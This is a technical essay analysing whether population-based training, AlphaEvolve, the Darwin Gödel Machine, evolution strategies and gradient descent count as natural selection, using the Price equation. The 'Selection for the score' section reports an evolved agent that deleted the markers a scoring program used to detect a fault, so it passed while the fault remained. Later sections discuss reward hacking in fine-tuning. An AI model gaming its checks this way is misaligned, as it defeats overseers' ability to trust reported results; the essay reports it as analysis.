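Training a neural network requires choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each gradient step. Engineers used to try many fixed settings in parallel and keep the best network at the end, a method called random search when the settings are random. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed changing the settings during training. The authors, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained between 10 and 80 networks at once and repeated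 this cycle:

- Each network trains by gradient descent for a while, using its own hyperparameters.
- The program measures each network's performance.
- If a network is in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its parameters and hyperparameters with those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
- The program then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

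In another version, the program compares a network's last ten rewards with those of one other network, and copies the other network only if its rewards are higher by a statistically significant margin. This reduces drift, because a few lucky games are less likely to get a network copied.

Population-based training beat random search with the same number of networks in every area tested. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, the best agent's average score rose from 93% to 106% of a human's. On four Atari games, it rose from 147% to 181%. On small StarCraft II tasks, it rose only from 36% to 39%. In machine translation, the method slightly outperformed a heavily hand-tuned schedule.

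Population-based training trains several networks at once and replaces some with copies of others, based on their measured performance. This copying step is selection, but most of what a network can do comes from gradient descent. Random search, which copies nothing and only picks the best network at the end, already reached 93% on DeepMind Lab.

The Price equation separates the contribution of selection from that of training. Suppose 20 networks have scores of 1 to 20, which average 10.5. The program replaces the bottom four, which average 2.5, with one copy of each of the top four, which average 18.5. This raises the population's average by 3.2, which is the selection term. If gradient descent then adds 5 points to every network before the next round, transmission bias is 5, and selection has supplied 3.2 of the total gain of 8.2 points. If someone shuffled the scores among the networks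 before copying, the expected selection term would be zero, but training would still add 5 points.

In a simple genetic algorithm, transmission bias usually lowers the average score, because most mutations of a good string are harmful. In population-based training, it is large and positive, and it is also heritable, because a copy receives the parameters that its parent learned. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and Jaderberg and colleagues cite earlier Lamarckian algorithms as related to their own. If one agent finds a reward early by luck and learns from it, copying spreads what it learned to the others.

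Copying also spreads the lucky agent's other traits. The copies inherit its gradient step size along with its parameters, though the step size may have had nothing to do with its success. If so, there would be, in Sober's terms, selection of that step size but not selection for it.

### Takeover in a population of 20

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of two of their populations. In each, every network at the end of training descended from a single initial network. Drift also produces this result, so whether it is strong evidence of selection depends on how long it took.

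Suppose a program has 20 networks with fixed scores, and in each round it replaces the bottom four with copies of networks drawn at random from the top four. In the first round, the best network is one of the top four, so on average it gains one copy. In the second round, it and its copy are two of the top four, so on average they gain two more. After that, the top four are all the best network or its copies, and they gain four per round. With average draws, their number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the best network takes over in six rounds. When the random variation in the draws is included, the mean is about 6.6 rounds.

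If the scores were random numbers drawn afresh in each round, one network's descendants would still fill the population after roughly 65 rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the number of surviving families can only fall under their copying rule, because nothing creates a new family. A common ancestor is therefore inevitable in a long enough run, and only a takeover much faster than drift would be evidence of selection. In real training the scores keep changing, so a takeover should take longer than 6.6 rounds.

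### Changing the population and what is copied

The original paper on population-based training includes experiments that in effect intervene on selection. One varied the number of networks on the Atari games. The table gives the difference in score between the best network from population-based training and the best from random search with the same number of networks, averaged over three repetitions.

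| Game | 10 networks | 20 networks | 40 networks | 80 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With ten networks, copying gave no benefit on average. With 20, the average gain was about 21%, and with 80 it was about 29%. We would expect this from selection, since a small population soon consists of near-identical copies, which leaves little to select from. However, Enduro does not fit the pattern, and with three repetitions the smaller differences could be due to chance.

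Another experiment varied what the program copied. On four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 networks, random search scored 57.5 on average. Copying both parameters and hyperparameters raised this to 68.4. Copying only the parameters gave 55.3, which was better than random search on two levels and worse on the other two. Copying only the hyperparameters gave 43.4.

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that it matters to copy a network's parameters and hyperparameters together, probably because a hyperparameter suits a particular stage of training. A small gradient step, for example, may be best for a network that is already good but hold back a poor one. If so, selection acts on the parameters and hyperparameters as a single trait, and copying only one of them breaks the correlation between parent and offspring that Altenberg identified. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained networks from the start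 with the hyperparameters that the full method had reached by the end. These networks did worse, so the benefit came from changing the hyperparameters during training as well as from finding good ones.

These experiments lack the shuffling test, a control in which the networks to copy are chosen at random. It would keep the copying and the random changes to the hyperparameters but remove the link to performance, so comparing it with the full method would measure the effect of selection alone. This control would be easy to add to any of the experiments.

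### AlphaEvolve

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and current ones can write computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that uses language models in place of random mutation. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

- It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other good programs as inspiration.
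- It puts these and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
- The language model writes a change to the parent program.
- The system runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database.

The database keeps its programs varied in two ways. It sorts them by their features and keeps the best of each kind, and it divides the population into separate "islands".

Novikov and colleagues used this system to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record for methods of this general kind was 49, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. They also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google has since offered the system to customers, as Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes.

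*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports further results from AlphaEvolve, says that AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection". The comparison is fair because programs differ, better ones become parents more often, and a child contains most of its parent's code. But the variation is very different from that in nature. A language model reads the program and its scores and proposes a change that should help, which biologists would call directed variation. A mutation in DNA is no more likely to occur because it would be useful.

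A good enough language model might find the answer without any evolution. The usual control gives the model the starting program every time, so that it never builds on its own earlier work. Novikov and colleagues ran this control on two problems, and it did worse than the full system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, compared the control with a plain evolutionary loop and with its full method. Only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square. With 26 circles, the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to reach the same result.

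This control removes inheritance but keeps selection, because someone still picks the best of the many programs the model writes. It therefore tests whether selection has to build up over generations, and for these problems it has to.

Other experiments keep the evolutionary loop and change the source of variation. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) searches the research literature before it proposes a change. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with this step and only to 0.797 without it. On a circle-packing task, it rose from 0.389 to 2.981 with the step and to 2.735 without it. *CVEvolve* (2026) lets a language model inspect the data and test its own ideas within each round. On images kept out of the search, its best program had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve,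 a public imitation of AlphaEvolve. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part, as an experiment that removed only that part would.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) is the fullest study of what happens inside these searches. It covers 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 steps in each run. Most steps led to dead ends. The chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program, but this was not the change most likely to help.

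The short chains suggest that selection had little time to accumulate improvements. Choosing every parent at random from all the earlier programs would also give a chain of about five after 75 steps, so the length of the chains is no evidence that the searches built on their best work. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. But some results need longer chains, such as AlphaEvolve's search program for matrix multiplication, which took 15 mutations.

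### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to programs that rewrite themselves. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be produced in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

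The system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Only the code changes, while the language model stays fixed. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of every working agent it produces. In each round, it picks parents from the archive. Another language model reads a record of each parent's failed tasks and suggests one improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

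The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the fraction of benchmark tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solved 20% gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine or ten working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Fitness therefore depends on an agent's score and on how often the system has already used it.

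After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full version. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), after an OpenAI audit found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. This makes the absolute scores doubtful, but it matters less for comparisons between versions of the system, because all of them were scored with the same tests and their order on Polyglot is the same.

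| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive is the most informative about selection. It keeps each new agent that can still edit code, even if the agent scores lower than its parent. The language model still tries to improve the agent in every round, but nothing favours the changes that succeed. This version gained 3 points on one benchmark and none on the other, so directed variation achieved very little here without selection by score.

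In the third row, selection works as usual but the first agent writes all the changes, so the source of variation never improves. This version achieved about 60% of the full system's gain. The fourth row has the strictest selection and also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that always picks the best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

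These results come from very few runs. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system's run on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The difference between the third and fourth rows is too small to support a conclusion, but the gap between the version without an archive and the others is large.

The design relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is a case of Altenberg's condition, because selecting parents by score helps only if high-scoring parents produce better offspring. Wang and colleagues questioned the assumption with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for keeping the archive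 and choosing parents are also fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents also allows changes to the procedure for modifying agents.

### Does directed variation leave less for selection to explain?

Selection eventually matters less as the language model gets better at writing improvements, but this effect appears late. Suppose a helpful change adds 5 points to a program's score and any other change subtracts 2. A system without selection keeps every change, while one with selection writes ten changes to the same program and keeps the best one, or the original if none helps.

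| Share of changes that help | Average gain per change, no selection | Average gain per round, with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.3 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 5.0 |

When the share of helpful changes rises from 10% to 30%, the gain with selection grows by about half, but the difference due to selection barely changes, from 4.6 to 4.8 points. It falls to 0.7 points only when nearly all changes help. So a better language model speeds up the process long before it makes selection unnecessary.

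The Darwin Gödel Machine was far from that point. Only 51.3% of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. But it used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better programmers. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models and no archive to find out whether selection still makes as large a difference.

We also cannot attribute a fixed percentage of the improvement to selection. On SWE-bench, the full Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points, the version without selection by score gained 3, and the version with a fixed source of variation gained 19. The contributions of selection and variation do not add up to a total, because selection needs good variants to choose from and good variants accumulate only if something keeps them. The versions can still be compared, and removing selection reduced the gain more than stopping the source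 of variation from improving.

### Selection for the score

Selection favours whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on programming contests, where the search had access to public tests but not to the organisers' private ones. Two of the four systems improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones in at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's changes lowered its private rating by 1,610 even though its public score improved. Researchers who used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors for Google's Gemini models similarly report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a normal part of using the system was working out why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores being optimised.

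The agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine may show a milder form of this. Zhang and colleagues tested them with language models other than the one used during evolution and concluded that the improvements carry over. On SWE-bench, the improvements carried over to a newer Claude model, with a gain of 40.5 points. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only a little over 1 point with either of two Claude models. Selection on Polyglot may have favoured code that made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

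Another experiment used the system to reduce a fault in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the fault, but the fault remained. Random changes to a program would very rarely produce this trick, but a language model can write it in a single edit. Directed variation therefore gives selection more ways to raise the score, including ways that defeat the purpose of the test.

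## Do evolution strategies select variants or estimate a gradient?

Modern evolution strategies use a population of variants to estimate a gradient. In each round, a program makes many altered copies of one neural network and scores them, as a genetic algorithm would. It then deletes every copy and uses the scores to decide which way to adjust the original network's weights. The name comes from methods that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published in the 1970s, some of which bred from the best variants.

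### The update rule

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and F for its score. One round has three steps:

1. The program draws n random perturbations, e₁ to eₙ. Each contains one random number per parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It scores n copies of the network with parameters θ + σeᵢ. The setting σ determines how far the copies lie from the original.
3. It moves the original by the score-weighted average of the perturbations:

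θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ Fᵢeᵢ

Here α sets the step size. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in 2017 to train networks for Atari games and simulated robots.

Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, currently 2, and its score is 10 − (θ − 3)². With σ = 0.1 and perturbations of +1 and −1, the copies at 2.1 and 1.9 score 9.19 and 8.79. The sum of score times perturbation is 0.40, and dividing this by nσ = 0.2 gives 2. If α is 0.01, θ moves from 2 to 2.02.

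This step has the form of selection. If the two copies reproduced in proportion to their scores, the average parameter value would rise from 2 to 2.0022. The Price equation gives the same increase of 0.0022, which is the covariance between score and parameter value (0.02) divided by the average score (8.99). Since the perturbations have mean zero, the expected value of Fᵢeᵢ is the covariance between score and perturbation. The update therefore estimates Price's selection term multiplied by a constant, which is 1 if α equals σ² divided by the average score.

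The 2 is also the slope of the score at θ = 2, which is 2 × (3 − 2). In general, the rule estimates the slope of a smoothed score, J(θ), which is the average of F(θ + σe) over all possible perturbations e. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation. Raising θ slightly makes copies above it more likely and copies below it less likely. For a normal distribution, the likelihood of the copy with perturbation e changes at the relative rate e/σ. The slope of J is therefore the average of F × e/σ, and the update takes this average over a sample of n copies. The estimate is unbiased, so its errors average to zero.

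Both readings are mathematically correct, so the difference must be in what the program does after scoring. Under selection, the next generation would be 51.1% copies of the network at 2.1 and 48.9% copies of the one at 1.9. An evolution strategy discards both and starts the next round from one network at 2.02, with new perturbations around it.

### Strategies that keep the best copies

In the simplest of the older strategies, the best copy becomes the parent of the next round. The copy at 2.1 would replace the original and pass on its whole perturbation. This is selection in the same sense as in a genetic algorithm.

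CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) lies between selecting variants and estimating a gradient. In its usual form it ranks the copies, discards the worse half and centres the next round on a weighted average of the rest. Discarding the worse half is truncation selection, but the survivors are then blended into a single point. CMA-ES also adapts its perturbations to the results, so the next round inherits a pattern of variation as well as a starting point. If good copies tend to have two parameters raised together, later perturbations will raise them together more often.

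The table that stores this pattern has about d²/2 entries for d parameters, which is 1.3 million entries for 1,600 parameters but about 25 quintillion for 7 billion. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier uses of CMA-ES on language models, one adjusting 325 parameters and the other at most 1,600.

Natural evolution strategies, which Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced in 2008, follow the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of copies rather than the parameters. If σ is fixed and the same for every parameter, the natural gradient is just the ordinary gradient multiplied by σ². In the example, the result is 0.02, which is the covariance in the Price equation. The full method also adjusts the spread of the copies during training, but Salimans and colleagues left this out, as does most of the recent work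 on language models.

### Smoothing favours flat regions

The smoothed score differs from the score of the network itself unless σ is very small. Suppose a landscape has two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One has height 1.0 and width 0.1, and the other has height 0.6 and width 1, where the width is the standard deviation of the bell curve. Smoothing lowers a peak of height h and width w to

h × w / √(w² + σ²)

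| σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Wide peak after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.600 |
| 0.135 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.537 |

When σ is above about 0.135, the lower, wider peak is better, because most copies of a network on the narrow peak fall off it. With more parameters, the wide peak becomes better at a smaller σ, about 0.033 for peaks of the same widths in ten dimensions. An evolution strategy still climbs from wherever it starts, so it may not find the higher smoothed peak.

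*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect on landscapes with two parameters. One was a hill with a hole at its summit, and the score inside the hole was zero. With σ = 0.16, the strategy settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the copies around it landed on the high ground. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient ascent did.

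Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows a gradient. All three methods reached a score of about 6,000. They made 1,000 perturbed copies of each trained network and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from either of the other methods.

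The genetic algorithm's mutations during training were about nine times smaller than the evolution strategy's perturbations, because larger mutations had made the algorithm unstable. Comparing the two therefore does not separate the effect of the method from that of perturbation size. The experiments with two parameters isolate the effect of perturbation size, since they varied σ within one method.

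Real selection can favour flat regions too. Quasispecies theory describes populations with so many mutations that each successful type is surrounded by a cloud of its own mutants. It predicts that the cloud with the highest average replication rate wins, even if another cloud contains the fastest single type. Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, tested this with small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, and one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. According to Caltech's account of the work, a slower type on a broad peak can beat a faster one on a narrow peak when mutation rates are high.

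A type that leaves fewer offspring can have more survivors when mutations are frequent, if those mutations kill fewer of its offspring. Suppose a fast type leaves 2 offspring and a slow type leaves 1.5. A mutation has a 50% chance of killing a fast type's offspring and a 10% chance of killing a slow type's. If 20% of offspring mutate, the fast type leaves 1.8 survivors and the slow type leaves 1.47. If 80% mutate, the fast type leaves 1.2 and the slow type leaves 1.38.

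In that case, the flat type wins because its mutated offspring survive to reproduce. An evolution strategy deletes its perturbed copies however well they perform, and it moves toward flat regions because it averages the copies' scores. Robust networks are therefore not evidence that the training method that produced them works by selection.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a particular task, often by reinforcement learning. Few researchers expected evolution strategies to work for fine-tuning, because random perturbations of billions of parameters seemed very unlikely to give a useful direction for changing them. Salimans and colleagues had used 10,000 perturbations per round even on far smaller networks.

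Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of seven models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per round. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the results with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

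The evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. The smallest model improved from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5%.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking, with GRPO slightly ahead of the evolution strategy in most comparisons across two models and four tasks. The experiments used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on Countdown for the two models that both groups trained.

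| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | Best GRPO, Qiu | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two groups got almost the same result from the evolution strategy but very different results from GRPO. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported therefore seems to come at least partly from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues did confirm that the evolution strategy works with only 30 copies, which is still surprising.

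Qiu and colleagues also claimed that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, whether or not they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the training included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy needed no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggested that a network that hacks the reward usually has neighbours that score badly, so its smoothed score is low.

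Smoothing would only rule out hacks that depend on precise parameter values. If a wide range of parameter values produces a hack, the hack forms a broad peak, which smoothing favours. The experiment was also small, with one model, two training questions and four runs per setting.

Their claim about stability has better support. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of the reward was at most 0.008 with the evolution strategy and at least 0.038 with GRPO. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained another model three times with each method on four tasks. Accuracy on the task just learned also varied less with the evolution strategy. But even the untrained model's measured accuracy varied more in their GRPO runs, so part of the difference comes from the measurement.

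### Forgetting and drift

Abdi and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with an evolution strategy lose some of their earlier abilities. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO instead. These results come from one model and one test of earlier abilities.

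Hoy and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. They repeated the training on a Llama model, once with each method. Its accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while the evolution strategy trained it on the other three tasks, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

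Their explanation involves a form of drift. A language model has billions of parameters, and changing them in most directions hardly affects the score on a given task. But a copy that scores well carries a random change in every direction, and the update moves the network towards all of these changes, including those that had nothing to do with the score. In Sober's terms, there is selection of the irrelevant changes without selection for them.

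If every direction were irrelevant, the network would take a random walk. After T rounds with n copies each, the expected squared distance from the starting point would be

α² T d / n

where d is the number of parameters and α includes the factor 1/σ. Drift in the Wright-Fisher model also has a variance inversely proportional to the size of the population. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds per task. With 4 billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. With GRPO, they were 1.0 and 1.8.

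Nearly all the movement was drift, yet accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1%. According to the paper's analysis, when the score changes linearly with the parameters, at most about eight billionths of a step's squared length lies along the gradient. That is enough to improve the score because the useful parts of successive steps add up, while the random parts mostly cancel.

Drift could also explain the forgetting. Hoy and colleagues moved a trained model further along the direction the evolution strategy had taken, and its general abilities declined about as much as when they moved it in a random direction. Repeating the training with a larger population would test this more directly. Both studies of forgetting used 30 copies, and using 120 should halve the distance the network drifts.

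### Populations of a million

Large populations require a lot of computation because the program has to run a separate version of the network for each copy. Sarkar and colleagues reduced this computation with a method called EGGROLL. A network stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. EGGROLL builds each perturbation of a matrix by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them, so a perturbation of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters.

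Researchers used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of between 2 and 1,048,576. The largest population had the lowest error, 3.40 bits per byte of text, and a population of two did much worse than large ones on the same data. A network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent had an error of 3.58, but it had a different design, and the evolution strategy needed about 180 times as much computing time to reach 3.40.

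Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on Countdown with EGGROLL and with GRPO, using the same hardware for the same time. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. They chose RWKV-7, which uses little memory when generating text. This let EGGROLL run 1,024 copies at once, while GRPO could generate only 64 answers at once. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

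In EGGROLL, too, each round starts from a network that differs from every copy the program scored, so no copy is its parent. Each copy differs from the original by a simple pattern, a single column times a single row. The update adds up thousands of these patterns, so it can change a matrix in a way that no single copy could.

Later work has treated EGGROLL as a way to estimate a gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, proved that EGGROLL's average update is exactly the gradient if the score is a quadratic function of the parameters. They also calculated that its simple perturbations add only 0.098% to the sampling variance for matrices 4,096 wide, assuming the score is locally close to linear. Their own version scores one copy per direction, where EGGROLL scores two. It did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments with the same training time,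 and significantly worse in none.

### Applying the four checks

Evolution strategies pass the first check because each round has several variants. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' program perturbs a network, scores it and then restores it. Variants that share a processor therefore exist one after another, but this doesn't affect the result.

Evolution strategies fail the second check, which requires copying with inheritance. Each copy contributes very little to the new network, although the network could be seen as a child of 30 parents, with the better ones contributing more. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, a copy whose score is two standard deviations above average passes on about 3% of its perturbation, whereas a strategy that keeps the best copy passes on all of it. A copy with a below-average score pushes the network away from its perturbation, which no biological parent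 does.

The third check is whether a trait causes differences in copying. Evolution strategies fail this check too, because they don't copy variants. A helpful perturbation raises a variant's score, but the score only sets the perturbation's weight in an average.

The fourth check gives a mixed result. Shuffling the scores among the copies would make the expected update zero and stop learning, as the covariance formula predicts, though the model in Hoy and colleagues' first experiment should still drift by about 87 units. But someone who regards the method as gradient estimation would predict the same.

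Damaging a copy after it has been scored would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose someone overwrote the best copy with random numbers just after the program scored it. If the strategy bred from the best copy, the damaged network would become the next parent and training would collapse. The damage would not affect a modern evolution strategy, because the program computes the update from only each copy's score and the random numbers used to perturb it.

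## Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

Gradient descent is not a form of natural selection, although several theorems show that selection among tiny random mutations moves a network in the same direction on average. These theorems are the best argument for treating the two as one process, but they only describe the direction of movement. Whether a process counts as selection depends on how it produces that movement.

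### Random mutation that follows the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied one of the simplest ways to evolve a neural network. The program keeps a single network and repeats three steps:

1. It adds a random number to every parameter. These numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. It measures the change in the loss, ΔU.
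3. It keeps the mutant if the loss did not rise. If the loss rose, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise returns to the parent.

The setting β controls how strictly the program rejects mutants that raise the loss. If β is infinite, it rejects all of them. This acceptance rule is called the Metropolis rule, and physicists have used it to simulate particles since the 1950s.

To see why the gradient appears, consider one parameter for which the loss has slope g, and suppose g is positive. A mutation of +e and a mutation of −e are equally likely. The program always keeps −e, because it lowers the loss. The mutation +e raises the loss by about ge, so the program keeps it with probability of about 1 − βge. Averaged over the two, the movement is −βge²/2. Since the average of e² is σ², the average movement per trial is

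−(βσ²/2) g

With many parameters, the average step is −(βσ²/2) times the gradient. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

The noise can be much larger than the average step. Suppose the slope is 2, σ is 0.001 and β is 10. Each trial then lowers the parameter by 0.00001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. After 10,000 trials, the parameter has fallen by 0.1 on average, but the standard deviation is also 0.1, so the parameter has risen in about one run in six. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.01.

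If β is infinite, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

The proof is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, so Whitelam and colleagues used simulations to test mutations of ordinary size. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, using either gradient descent or mutation with infinite β. Single runs of mutation scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average value of every parameter over 100 mutation runs was almost the same as its value under gradient descent. With β set to 1,000 instead of infinity, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still resembled it.

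The correspondence broke down in the deeper network when the mutations were 1,000 times larger. Mutations of some sizes can still train a network even though they no longer follow gradient descent, but if the mutations are too large, the network stops learning.

The same calculation applies to the algorithm of Paixão and colleagues, which accepts a mutation with a probability equal to its chance of taking over a population. For a population of 20 and very small mutations, the average step is 0.95βσ² times the slope of the score. The result therefore covers a standard model of population genetics as well as a rule from physics.

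### Sourbut's theorem and its assumptions

Oly Sourbut proved a similar theorem for any rule that favours fitter mutants. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two is chosen as the next parent. The greater the mutant's advantage in fitness, the more likely it is to be chosen. Sourbut showed that the average step to the next successful mutant points exactly along the gradient of fitness.

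The proof relies on symmetry. Mutations at the same angle to the gradient are equally likely and equally fit, so their sideways parts cancel. Uphill mutations are selected more often than downhill ones, so the average step points uphill.

The theorem makes six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of natural selection in the wild.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | The slope changes with the environment or the population, so selection can follow it at every moment and still go in circles or settle at a mixture of types |
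| A genome is a list of continuous numbers | There is no gradient, only differences in fitness between neighbouring genomes |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step leans towards the directions in which mutations are larger |
| Mutations are infinitely small | The average step also depends on how the fitness landscape curves |
| The population has one or two members | The theorem still holds if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one appears |
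| Genomes do not recombine | With thorough mixing, the theorem extends to many mutations spreading at once, provided that they are tiny and the population never splits into species |

Unequal mutation sizes can have a large effect. Suppose fitness rises equally steeply with two parameters, but mutations are three times as large in the second. The average step is then nine times as large in the second parameter, because the step is proportional to the variance of the mutations.

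*Genes did misalignment first* says Sourbut's result gives conditions under which "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs" in both processes. This overstates the result, because two runs of the mutation process from the same starting point will usually give different networks. The theorem covers only the direction of the average step.

### Frank's law and the missing population

The equation that Frank derived from the Price equation to cover both selection and gradient descent is called the force-metric-bias law:

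Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ
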